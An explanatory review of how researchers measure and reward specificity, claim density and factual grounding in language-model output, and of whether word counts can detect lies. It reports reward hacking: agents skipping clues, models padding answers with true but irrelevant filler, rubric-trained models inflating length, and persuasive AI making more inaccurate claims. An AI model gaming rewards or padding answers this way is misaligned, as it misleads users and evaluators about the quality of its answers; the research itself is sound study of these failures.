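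Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, trained search agents on puzzles with one short answer that depends on a chain of facts, such as identifying a person from clues about a school, a film and a prize. When they rewarded only correct answers, the agents learned to check the last few clues and ignore the rest. After this reinforcement learning, a 30-billion-parameter agent cited fewer pages (3.5, down from 3.8), and those pages supported fewer clues (5.3 out of about 10, down from 6.2). *MCite-RL* (2026), which trained a model to answer questions from visual documents, found that citation precision rose slightly without any citation reward, so the effect of rewarding answers alone may depend on the task. Adding a citation reward raised precision further and made the model's outputs less varied, which the paper regards as a gain in confidence and robustness.

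Zhang and colleagues then added a reward for evidence. A judge model checks whether the answer names the people and things in each clue, whether the cited pages support the clue, and whether the supported clues connect to the final answer. A correct answer earns 0.7 points plus up to 0.3 for evidence, and a wrong answer earns nothing. The agent trained this way cited 4.3 pages, supported 6.6 clues, and solved more puzzles.

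The program reads at most 20 cited pages, to stop an agent from citing everything it finds on the chance that something matches. When Zhang and colleagues removed the check for connections from a smaller agent's training, the agent learned to find people who fitted individual clues but had nothing to do with the answer. Its accuracy on BrowseComp, a set of hard search questions, fell from 17.5% to 15.1%. The pages it cited were real and supported true statements, so a measure of citation precision would not have caught the problem.

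Raising the weight of the evidence reward from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered accuracy on all four test sets, including a drop from 50.2% to 42.4% on GAIA. Giving the evidence reward to wrong answers as well hurt accuracy even more, reducing it to 13.3% on BrowseComp.

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Shao and colleagues trained a comparison model with a reward that only counted citations, so their results can't show how much fabrication such a reward would cause. There is also some doubt about the judges' accuracy. Zhang and colleagues checked by hand whether their judge had correctly decided if the cited pages supported each of 164 clues, and found that it had 95% of the time. But the answers they checked came from the agent before reinforcement learning had trained it to satisfy the judge. Repeating the check on the finished agent's answers would show whether the judge had stayed that accurate.

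## What does named-entity density measure?

Named-entity density measures how many names, dates and figures a text contains for its length. These details can make a text look well researched even if it cites nothing. Researchers mostly use the measure to estimate how specific a text is, though some deception researchers have also counted names as possible signs of a truthful account.

A named-entity recognizer is a program that finds the names. It splits the text into words or tokens and labels each one. In "Ines Brandt joined the Bank of Oslo in May", it labels "Ines" as the start of a person's name, "Brandt" as a continuation of that name and "joined" as not part of any name. It then joins the labelled words into spans, such as "Ines Brandt" and "Bank of Oslo". The Stanford recognizer, for example, is a statistical model that labels a whole sequence of words together, so the label of one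 word affects those of its neighbours. This helps it recognize that "Oslo" is part of a bank's name and that "May" is a month, not a hedge.

### One passage, four scores

Before dividing by the number of words or tokens, a program can count the entities in several ways. Here is an invented passage of 40 words:

> On 4 March 2019 the Harlow Port Authority sold 40% of Harlow Docks to Brandt Marine for $12 million. Brandt Marine then cut 300 jobs. Ines Brandt, who runs Brandt Marine, said the Harlow Port Authority had approved the cuts.

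| What the program counts | Count | Density |
|---|---|---|
| People, places and organizations, each counted once | 4 | 0.10 |
| The same, plus dates, percentages and sums of money | 7 | 0.175 |
| The same, counting every mention | 10 | 0.25 |
| The same, counting every word in each mention | 22 | 0.55 |

The score rises more than fivefold without any change to the text. A recognizer with a label for plain numbers would also count the 300 jobs.

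Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, counted percentages, sums of money, dates, times, and the names of people, places and organizations. Their method would give 0.25 here if they counted every mention. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) tells a language model to count almost the same seven types, with each name as one unit. *Text Summarization of Czech News Articles Using Named Entities* (2021) counts the tokens inside names, and summarizes an article with its highest-density sentence. Counting tokens favours long names, since "Ministry of Agriculture, Food and Rural Affairs" contributes seven words and "Spain, France and Italy" only three. *A Mechanism and Optimization Study on the Impact of Information Density* (2026) also counts tokens, but adds a correction for sentence length that would raise the last score in the table from 0.55 to about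 0.75 (using natural logarithms).

The list of entity types can matter even more. *ScienceExamCER* (2019) compared hand-labelled text collections and found that the share of words inside an entity ranged from 12% to 59%. In one collection, catch-all labels such as "object" and "abstract" covered 40.5% of the words. A density of 0.15 therefore means little unless we know how the researchers counted entities.

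### Specific, informative and grounded

A text is specific if it names particulars, informative if it tells the reader something new, and grounded if sources support the particulars. A count of names is most closely related to specificity, but it can miss large differences even in specificity. *Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) compares "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" with "Tony Hawk was born in the United States". The first is more specific, but both contain two names.

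Writers can also be specific without using names. *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) describes a study in which annotators marked what made one sentence in a pair of similar sentences more specific than the other. In half the cases it was additional information, and in only 2% it was a named entity. Programs designed to measure specificity more broadly give inconsistent results. In *Sentence Specificity Scores for Collaborative Technical Documentation*, D'Antonio, Townsend and Manias (2026) ran two of them on the same sentences from Wikipedia and software manuals, and the agreement between the two rankings was between −0.07 and 0.51, depending on the source.

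Names also don't make a text informative. Yang and Nenkova (2017), in *Combining Lexical and Syntactic Features for Detecting Content-dense Texts in News*, call the opening of a news story content-dense if it reports the important facts of an event directly. One of their content-dense examples reports that Evo Morales had won Bolivia's presidential election. An example that isn't content-dense describes the American football player Corey Dillon, tired and muddy, sitting on a bench near the end of a game. A hand count using Hope and colleagues' seven entity types gives 6 entities in 81 words for the election story (0.074) and 7 in 82 for the football story (0.085), so the less informative opening has the higher density.

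The next passage is dense in names and false throughout:

> Isaac Newton was born in Vienna on 3 June 1790. He studied under Johann Sebastian Bach at the University of Lisbon and sold his first telescope to Napoleon for $500.

It has seven entities in 30 words, a density of 0.23. Correcting it would not necessarily change the score. "Isaac Newton was born in Woolsthorpe on 25 December 1642" is true (by the calendar England used then) and has three entities in ten words, the same as the false version. Models make this kind of mistake too. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) examined wrong answers from Japanese language models and found many that replaced a name with another of the same type, such as one former prime minister with another. Other mistakes raise the density. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of 4,000 model answers in Arabic, has separate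 labels for invented entities and for details more specific than the evidence allows.

### Names in companies' risk reports

Since 2005, US regulators have required companies to describe their main risks in their annual reports and told them to avoid text that could apply to any firm. Hope and colleagues wanted to know whether specific descriptions are more useful to investors. They ran the Stanford recognizer on 14,865 of these risk sections, filed from 2006 to 2011, and found an average density of 0.054.

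To validate the measure, they asked accounting students to rate risk sections from 1 ("not specific at all") to 5 ("very specific"). Across 94 ratings, the correlation with the program's score was 0.51, about as strong as the 0.55 that Pei and Jurgens found between hedge counts and rated certainty. Density therefore accounts for about 26% of the variation in the ratings. All the sections had between 1,200 and 2,000 words, so differences in length probably explain little of the relation. Limiting the range of lengths was useful because Ellinger and colleagues found correlations of 0.45 to 0.68 between the number of words in a sentence and how specific people thought it was.

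However, the students' instructions make the result less convincing. They defined a specific disclosure as one that could not apply to other firms, but illustrated the scale with five sentences about competition. The 5-point sentence mentions Google, Google Search, the United States, a figure of 30%, Microsoft and Bing. Each lower-scoring sentence drops one or more of these details, and the 1-point sentence has no names or numbers. The examples in effect taught the students to look for the same things as the program. Raters who had seen only the definition would have provided a better test.

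Hope and colleagues then looked at how much share prices moved, in either direction, in the three days around a report's publication. Prices moved slightly more when the risk section was more specific. An increase of one standard deviation in density went with an extra 0.08 percentage points of movement, compared with an average movement of 4%. To check whether some lasting feature of the firms was responsible, they looked at price movements from 2001 to 2004, before the risk section was compulsory, and found that the density of a firm's 2006 risk section did not predict them.

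Most of the effect came from numbers. Sums of money and dates were most clearly related to price movements, while names of people, places and organizations had no statistically significant relation to them. A measure that counted only names might therefore have shown no effect.

Hope and colleagues also studied 627 cases in which Morgan Stanley analysts had published an optimistic and a pessimistic valuation of a firm. A wide gap between the two should indicate that the main forecast could be far off. It did so reliably only for firms with specific risk sections, which suggests that the details helped analysts judge the risks.

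None of this tests grounding. In a footnote, Hope and colleagues assume that firms can withhold specific information but can't provide false information. That is a reasonable simplification for reports that can lead to lawsuits, and if it holds, specific reports are also grounded. Nothing comparable keeps unsupported details out of a language model's output.

### Chain of Density

In *From Sparse to Dense* (2023), Adams, Fabbri and colleagues made density a goal for a language model. Their Chain of Density prompt has GPT-4 write five summaries of a news article. The first should be about 80 words and deliberately vague, with filler such as "this article discusses". Each new version should add one to three relevant entities that were missing, without getting longer or dropping any earlier ones.

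They did this for 100 articles, counting each entity once and dividing by the number of tokens. Four people then chose the best of the five summaries of each article, and GPT-4 rated the summaries from 1 to 5:

| Summary | Density | Share of votes | Informativeness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.089 | 8.3% | 4.34 | 4.96 |
| Second | 0.129 | 30.8% | 4.62 | 4.92 |
| Third | 0.148 | 23.0% | 4.67 | 4.84 |
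| Fourth | 0.158 | 22.5% | 4.74 | 4.75 |
| Fifth | 0.167 | 15.5% | 4.73 | 4.61 |

The median vote went to the third summary, and from this Adams and colleagues inferred a preferred density of about 0.15. Human-written summaries had a density of 0.151, compared with 0.122 for those GPT-4 wrote when simply asked for a very short summary. Adams and colleagues concluded that people prefer summaries that are denser than GPT-4's usual ones and almost as dense as human-written ones.

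The ratings are weak evidence for a particular density. The four raters had co-written the paper, and they agreed little more than they would have by chance (an agreement score of 0.112). The second summary was the most popular, and its density is much closer to that of the plain prompt. Weighting each summary's density by its share of the votes gives an average of 0.14.

The low score of the first summary is also hard to interpret, because the prompt asked for padding. Among the other four, the share of votes falls with each increase in density. Nobody voted on the human summaries or the ones from the plain prompt, so the claim that people prefer summaries denser than those GPT-4 normally writes depends on comparing averages.

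The case against very high density is stronger, since both the votes and GPT-4's coherence ratings support it. In one example, the fifth summary of a report about a collision between two racing drivers also lists who lapped which other drivers.

### Density as a target

If readers prefer a middle value, raising density improves summaries only up to a point. A developer who rewarded every additional name would push a model past that point, which is the extremal form of Goodhart's law. A validity test on summaries with a density below 0.15 would not reveal this problem, because density and quality would still rise together in that range.

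One way to limit name-stuffing is to give less credit for each additional name. In *Scoring Without the Engine*, Bajemon and Rochet (2026) use diminishing credit in a web-page score that combines eleven surface features. They rate each feature from 0 to 100, then transform the rating u to 100 × √(u/100). Raising a feature from 0 to 25 adds 50 points, and raising it from 25 to 100 adds only another 50. If density were scored this way, a model would gain less and less from adding names, but it would still never lose points for adding one.

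A reward could instead peak at a density of 0.15. That would stop a model from adding names indefinitely, but it wouldn't make the names relevant or correct. The false passage about Newton has a density of 0.23, and adding 17 words of filler would lower it to almost exactly 0.15.

The best density also varies by article. Adams and colleagues compare the second and third summaries of two articles. For a football report, naming the opposing team and its goalscorers improved the summary. For a report about a cyberattack on a French television network, adding the network's audience and partners made the summary worse, partly because the model squeezed other information into an awkward sentence to make room. In a 70-token summary, the difference between densities of 0.122 and 0.15 is only about two names, so which names the model adds probably matters more than how many.

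### Are denser texts better grounded?

No published study seems to have compared entity density with people's ratings of grounding. Adams and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how well the article supported each summary, and the average rating was between 4.96 and 5.00 at every density. But GPT-4 was rating its own summaries, which it had written with access to the article and an instruction to use only entities found there. The result is therefore weak evidence about a model that writes from memory.

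The nearest evidence on writing from memory comes from *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (2025), in which Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues labelled the errors in 157 biographies written by an early version of ChatGPT. Words outside named entities were part of an error 18.2% of the time, compared with more than 30% for many types of named entity. The rate for people's names was only 13.4%, probably because the prompt had already supplied the subject's name.

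These error rates are out of date, but a name or a date still offers more chances to be wrong than "he" or "on". Adding names to a biography therefore tends to add errors, unless the model knows the added facts better than the rest. But a model may use more names when it writes about famous people, whom it probably knows more about. Density and accuracy would then rise together across biographies, even if asking for more names made any one of them less accurate. To test this, researchers would have to request several versions of the same biography at different densities and have people check each one against sources.

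A more direct approach is to check the names themselves. *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (2022) counts a name as an error if it doesn't appear in a reference source, and accepts partial matches such as "Obama" for "Barack Hussein Obama II". If the source were an encyclopedia article about Newton, this method would catch Vienna, Bach and Napoleon unless the article mentioned them. It would miss the error in "Isaac Newton was born in Cambridge", because the article would certainly mention Cambridge, where Newton studied.

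## What happens when models are pushed to state more facts?

A program has to check the whole claim, not just the names, to catch an error like "Isaac Newton was born in Cambridge". So researchers use a language model to split a text into short statements that each make one checkable claim. Counting these statements gives the text's claim density.

*Core* (2024) describes the usual procedure for checking a text, in which a program first identifies the claims and then compares each one with a knowledge base or retrieved documents. Factual precision is the share of claims that these sources support. Measuring claim density requires only the first step, so a text can score highly even if nobody checks its claims.

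Counting claims picks up statements that contain no names, such as "Regular exercise lowers blood pressure", which counting names would miss. But claims are harder to count than names because they have no fixed boundaries. If only the date is wrong in "The lighthouse is a 38-metre granite tower from 1871", precision is 67% when a program splits the sentence into three claims and zero when it treats the sentence as one. *DecMetrics* (2025) notes that scores change with the number of claims a program extracts, and *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) warns that a precision score can reflect the splitting method as well as the model that wrote the text.

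Claims are also cheap to add. Suppose a model has to describe an imaginary lighthouse that first shone in 1871, has already given that date, and earns a point for each further claim:

| Added sentence | Any claim counts | Only supported claims count | Only supported, relevant claims count |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is 38 metres tall." (true) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "It is the tallest in Europe." (false) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
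| "Lighthouses help ships to navigate." (true of all lighthouses) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Its lamp was first lit in 1871." (a repeat) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Checking claims removes the reward for false ones, and a relevance test removes it for general remarks. Repeating a claim still earns a point under all three rules.

### Persuading people with unchecked claims

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) counted claims in conversations meant to change somebody's mind. British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a language model for two to ten turns, and rated it again. The three experiments had 76,977 participants and covered 19 models and 707 issues. Each model received one of eight prompts at random, including one to tell stories and one to present many high-quality facts.

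The prompt for facts worked best. It moved opinions by 10.6 points compared with a control group, while a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved them by 8.3. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 claims from about 91,000 conversations, and a version of it with web search rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. Overall, 81% of claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. But the models that persuaded best became less accurate when told to use facts:

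| Share of claims rated accurate | Prompt for facts | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

When prompted for facts, this GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts. Multiplying these averages gives roughly 16 accurate and 10 inaccurate claims with the prompt for facts, and at most 8 accurate and 2 inaccurate ones without it. A likely reason for the drop in accuracy is that the model runs out of relevant facts it can reproduce reliably and moves on to ones it reproduces less reliably.

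The number of claims also rose when nobody asked for facts. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change the person's opinion, then used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidates at each turn. For two open Llama models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and the number of claims by 1.15 per conversation, but lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Fine-tuning the same models on persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points, with no clear change in persuasion.

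The false claims look more like a by-product of making more claims than the cause of the persuasion. In one test, the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make up information, and it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary prompt for facts. This is weak evidence, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the conditions, inaccurate claims had no reliable extra effect on persuasion once the analysis accounted for the total number of claims.

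Two professional fact-checkers rated 198 messages to test the automatic ratings. Their average ratings correlated with the automatic ones at 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy. Both correlations are high partly because the researchers chose messages spread evenly from few claims to many and from inaccurate to accurate. All the messages came from an older GPT-4o, so the test doesn't show how reliable the ratings are for the newer models, whose conversations contained the most claims.

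### Limiting how much the AI can say

In a follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research. The AI systems, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, had instructions to persuade by providing information, and they beat the debaters by 4.6 points.

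The AI systems also wrote longer replies, averaging 294 words and arriving in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds. In the second experiment, the researchers limited some of the AI systems to the debaters' length and speed. The number of claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the AI's lead over debaters who had since received coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero.

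Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. This gap suggests that people couldn't recognize false claims. With so few groups, it could be partly luck, but other results suggest the same thing. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. People's feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

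Limiting length and speed affected more than the number of claims, so we can't conclude from it that claims caused the AI's advantage. When the researchers analysed the number of claims and the number of words together, claims were more strongly related to persuasion than words were. The AI systems used fewer hedges and boosters than people did, but this didn't explain their advantage, which was just as large after adjusting for both.

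However, persuasion doesn't seem to depend only on the number of claims. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies a total of fewer than five. The restricted AI made about 12 but only tied with them. The debaters may have chosen better arguments, or extra claims may add little in such short messages.

### Rewarding only supported claims

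Checking each claim should remove the incentive to invent facts. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on a reward that does this. A program called VeriScore extracts the claims in an answer and looks for supporting evidence with a web search. If the answer makes T claims and the evidence supports F of them, then

reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W

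The first term is approximately factual precision. The second rewards detail, with diminishing credit for each additional supported claim. The third is meant to keep answers relevant and helpful, with W equal to 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count.

Chen and colleagues tried several combinations and tested the results on six sets of questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons with the original model's answers that the trained model won, with GPT-4o as the judge:

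| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, little weight on detail (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
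| All three, more weight on detail (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding only precision raised it by 24.7 points and cut unsupported claims by more than half. But the trained model won only 43.5% of comparisons, because some of its facts were less relevant to the question. Adding a reward for detail made this worse, although both precision and the number of supported claims rose. In an early experiment, the researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about him, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

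The formula shows why this raises the score. Suppose a model makes ten claims about an obscure person and the evidence supports five. The first term is 5 ÷ 11 = 0.45. If the model adds 20 true statements about the person's profession, the term rises to 25 ÷ 31 = 0.81, although the answer contains no more correct information about the person. If the model instead drops the five unsupported claims, the term rises to 5 ÷ 6 = 0.83, so padding the answer raises it about as much as removing them.

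The relevance reward raised the win rate to 54.4% but lowered precision by 1.6 points. It is worth at most 0.1, so it can't outweigh the gain of 0.36 from padding in this example. It probably works best when the candidate answers have similar precision and a small bonus can decide between them. Increasing the weight on detail tenfold lowered the win rate to 45.7% but barely changed precision (67.0%, compared with 67.1%), so measuring precision alone would have missed the effect.

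The win rates depend on GPT-4o's preferences because no people rated these answers. The training used a different judge, the original Llama model, so the improvement is less likely to have come from learning one judge's preferences.

### True but off-topic filler

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce five methods for making models more factual, including the one by Chen and colleagues. They trained the same Llama model with each method and found no substantial improvement over the starting model on a common set of tests. For the method that rewards supported claims, they could run only about a tenth of the original training and updated a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, so their weak result doesn't refute the original gains.

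They also measured filler, which they define as claims that are supported but irrelevant to the question. It appeared in about two fifths of the long answers from every method that wrote long answers. For Chen and colleagues' method, it appeared in 36% of biographies, and answers with more filler tended to earn a higher reward. One prompt asked for a biography of a garden designer named Diego Suarez. The model said it might not have any information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. This answer scored 0.93 on the precision term, close to the maximum of 1. Asked for a biography of Rangi Te Kanawa, it wrote mainly about the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa and scored 0.67. (Both answers come from a first run that left out the relevance reward.)

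These results show that the reward favours filler, but they don't show that training on it taught the model to write more filler. The untrained model wrote filler too. Excluding irrelevant claims lowered precision on biographies by 6.8 points for the untrained model and 4.1 for the trained one. On more general questions, the drops were 12.7 and 15.3 points. The training run was short, and a full-length one might have produced a clearer increase. The short run may also explain why adding the relevance reward made no measurable difference here.

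The relevance filter also makes mistakes. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed with each other, their labels matched the filter's decision on 99% of the claims it had kept but only 55% of those it had removed as irrelevant. The true amount of filler is therefore probably lower than the filter's estimate.

VeriScore's checks have their own weaknesses. It gave separate credit for statements that one woman was "a community leader" and "an activist", and it counted bare song titles as supported claims. Its verdicts also depend on the source of evidence. When Amatya and colleagues replaced the web search with each person's Wikipedia article, precision fell by about 20 points for the methods with long answers. Much of that drop must come from true claims that weren't in the article.

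### Checklists that mostly ask for more

The rubrics developers use to train models on open-ended questions are more demanding than a general claim count, because a criterion such as "lists at least three symptoms" requires particular content, but they still mostly reward adding material. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) classified 12,956 criteria for 500 questions and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, while 8.6% rewarded avoiding errors or other unwanted content.

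One study trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and scientific questions and looked for two problems, one of which was the judge giving credit for criteria the answer didn't meet. With GPT-4o mini as the judge on medical questions, three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of newly earned credits early in training and 65% later. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

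A better judge can't fix the other problem, which is a rubric that omits something important. The three stronger models compared a model's medical answers from before and after it was trained with the better judge. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

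Answers nearly tripled in length and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones. Within the same question, answers that met more of the criteria for added content tended to have more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but their error rate was no higher (−0.01). The extra errors therefore seem to come from making more claims at about the same accuracy. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that these are correlations. They didn't train a comparison model on rubrics with more weight on avoiding errors.

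The instructions for the comparison without a rubric may have exaggerated the original model's lead. The judges had to count false claims and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is a sensible standard for medical advice, but it favours short answers over the long ones this training produces.

### Requiring every sentence to be correct and necessary

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reward called FORK that penalizes padding directly. FORK combines recall, the weighted share of rubric criteria that an answer meets, with a stricter form of precision, the share of the answer's sentences that are both correct and necessary.

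Each criterion carries one point of credit, divided equally among the sentences that address it. Sentences whose credit falls below a threshold set by the judge model count as unnecessary. If only one sentence gives the dose of a drug, it receives the full point, but if four sentences recommend seeing a doctor, each receives a quarter. With a threshold of 0.5, all four would fail, so a model scores better by making the recommendation once, whereas a simple relevance test would still reward the repetition.

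FORK combines recall and precision with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low. An answer with a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.2 scores 0.32, while one with 0.6 on both scores 0.6. Ryu and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on medical questions with several rewards:

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate against original | Length (original = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
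| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 1 |
| Rubric only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 3.8 |
| Rubric, plus criteria for necessity and correctness | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 3.5 |
| Rubric, updated during training | 38.7% | 26.8% | 10.6% | 3.6 |
| A judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 1.5 |
| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 1.5 |

Adding "every part is needed" and "every claim is correct" to the rubric hardly helped, perhaps because two extra criteria carry little weight in a long list. FORK more than doubled precision compared with training on the rubric alone, and kept most of the gain in recall. Rewarding a judge's overall preference produced a win rate similar to FORK's, but the resulting answers covered less of the rubric.

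FORK still depends on the rubric and the judge. A sentence earns credit only if it addresses a criterion, so if the rubric omits a dangerous drug interaction, a correct warning about it counts as unnecessary. The judge model also decides whether sentences are correct without the web search evidence that VeriScore uses, so a false claim will pass if the judge misclassifies it as correct.

The win rates depend on the judge's instructions. The table uses the same instructions as Mahmoud and colleagues. When Ryu and colleagues tried a different set, FORK's win rate rose from 68.0% to 84.8%, and the win rate of a FORK variant that used precision criteria written before training rose from 20.7% to 88.6%. They didn't report the rubric-only model's result with the new instructions, so its 3.1% may reflect the instructions as much as its answers. The precision and length figures don't depend on those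 instructions, so they are better evidence that FORK reduces padding.

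## Can word counts tell honest text from lies, and can lies be rewritten to pass?

Checking claims against sources can show that a text is wrong, but not whether its author believed it. Psychologists have therefore looked for signs of dishonesty in the wording itself. *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (Gröndahl and Asokan, 2019), a survey of research on deceptive writing, reports that ordinary readers do about as well as chance at spotting lies in text, so even a slightly informative word count would be an improvement.

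### Why lies might be worded differently

Newman, Pennebaker and colleagues, in *Lying Words* (2003), expected liars to use "I" and "my" less often, because these words mark a statement as the speaker's own, and to use more negative emotion words out of guilt. They also thought the effort of inventing a story would make lies simpler. Liars would then use fewer "exclusive" words ("but", "except", "without"), which separate what happened from what didn't, and more motion verbs like "walk" and "go", which are easy to string together.

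In 1981, the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye published the theory of reality monitoring, according to which memories of real events contain more sights, sounds, places and times than memories of imagined ones. If the same difference appears in the stories people tell, true stories should contain more of these details than invented ones.

The verifiability approach, which Galit Nahari and two colleagues described in 2014, focuses on details that somebody could check. "I had lunch with Paul at the station café and paid by card" gives an investigator a witness, a place and a payment record, whereas "I had lunch with a friend" gives nothing to follow up. The idea is that liars avoid checkable details because these could expose them. A count of named entities can roughly measure such details.

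Theories of deception disagree about whether liars sound more or less certain. A liar may stay vague for fear of getting caught, or sound very sure in order to persuade. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) lists both more "maybe" and more "definitely" among the cues that earlier research associates with lying. Because the predictions go in both directions, researchers can explain almost any difference they find.

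### What the early studies found

Newman and colleagues counted words with LIWC. Its developers originally made the program to study how writing about emotions affects health, so they didn't choose its categories for detecting lies.

The data were 568 texts that 287 students produced in five experiments. In three of the experiments, students argued for their real view on abortion and for the opposite view. In another, they described people they liked and disliked, both honestly and dishonestly. In the last, the researchers told half the students to steal a dollar, and all the students denied taking it. Newman and colleagues removed the topic-dependent LIWC categories and some others, leaving 29. For each experiment, they then built a formula from the other four and tested it on that one.

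The formula classified 61% of the texts correctly, and 67% when the topic was constant. Liars used fewer self-references, as expected, and also fewer references to other people. Their texts had more negative emotion words and were less complex. Testing the formula on a separate experiment was a good precaution, but 400 of the 568 texts were about abortion, so the formula had been fitted to other texts on the same subject before it classified these.

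In *Are computers effective lie detectors?* (2015), Hauch, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues combined results for 79 cues from 44 studies. On average, liars showed more signs of mental effort, expressed more negative emotion, distanced themselves more from events and used fewer sensory words. These results supported several theories of deception, but the overall effect was small.

Individual studies often disagree with these averages. *On lying and being lied to*, an analysis of 242 text chats, found that people used more sensory words when lying, contrary to what reality monitoring predicts. They also referred to other people more, whereas Newman and colleagues had found that liars did so less. Gröndahl and Asokan's survey lists cues that at least three studies had reported. Frequent use of "I" and similar words was a sign of lying in five studies, and infrequent use in four. They suggest that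 someone who wasn't at an event may avoid "I" when describing it, or may add it to sound like a witness. They found no evidence that deception affects style in the same way across topics.

In 2018, Bennett Kleinberg and three colleagues tested whether named entities could separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. *When lies are mostly truthful* (Loconte and Kleinberg, 2025) reports that the proportion of unique entities did so with scores, probably AUCs, of 0.67 for positive reviews and 0.65 for negative ones.

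### The same cues in different collections

Velutharambath and colleagues tested whether such cues work across different collections of texts. They built new collections in which a text counts as deceptive if its author doesn't believe it, whether or not it is true. In the latest version, people saw ten statements on matters like whether camels store fat or water in their humps. They chose the one they believed most strongly, gave their reasons, and then wrote one argument for it and one for the opposite statement. The English collection has 804 arguments.

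The researchers compared this collection with four older English ones. The table below shows three of those: opinions on controversial issues, people's plans for the coming week, and single sentences on any topic. The numbers are correlations, with positive values meaning the cue was more common in honest texts. Parentheses mark results that were not statistically significant after correction for testing many cues.

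| Cue | Arguments about facts | Opinions | Plans | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIWC's "authentic" score | (−0.05) | 0.22 | (−0.04) | −0.04 |
| Self-references | (−0.03) | 0.15 | 0.09 | (−0.04) |
| Names of people | (−0.03) | −0.08 | 0.13 | (0.02) |
| Perceptual details | (0.00) | 0.14 | (0.04) | (0.02) |
| Tentative words | (0.03) | (0.06) | (−0.01) | (0.01) |
| Certainty words | (−0.06) | (0.05) | 0.10 | −0.04 |
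| Number of words | (−0.09) | 0.25 | 0.11 | (−0.02) |

People's names were more common in honest statements about plans, but in opinions they were more common in the dishonest ones. This makes some sense, because a name in a plan ("I'm seeing Anna on Thursday") is a detail that can be checked, while a name in an essay on euthanasia usually isn't. The relation between certainty words and honesty also reversed between collections. Tentative words had no significant relation to honesty in any collection, so counting hedges would not have helped to find lies.

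Even the statistically significant correlations are weak. If word counts follow bell curves and there are equal numbers of honest and dishonest texts, a correlation of 0.13 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.57. The strongest correlation in any collection was 0.30, for the word "I" and its variants in opinions, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.67.

None of the cues was significant in the new collections. In English, a correlation had to reach roughly 0.12 to be significant, so a cue as strong as "I" was for opinions would have been obvious, but weaker ones could have been missed. *How Entangled is Factuality and Deception in German?* (Velutharambath, Wührl and Klinger, 2024) reports a similar result for a German collection, where none of 128 cues was significant after correction. Without correction, 13 were significant, when about six would be expected by chance, and the strongest correlation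 was −0.095.

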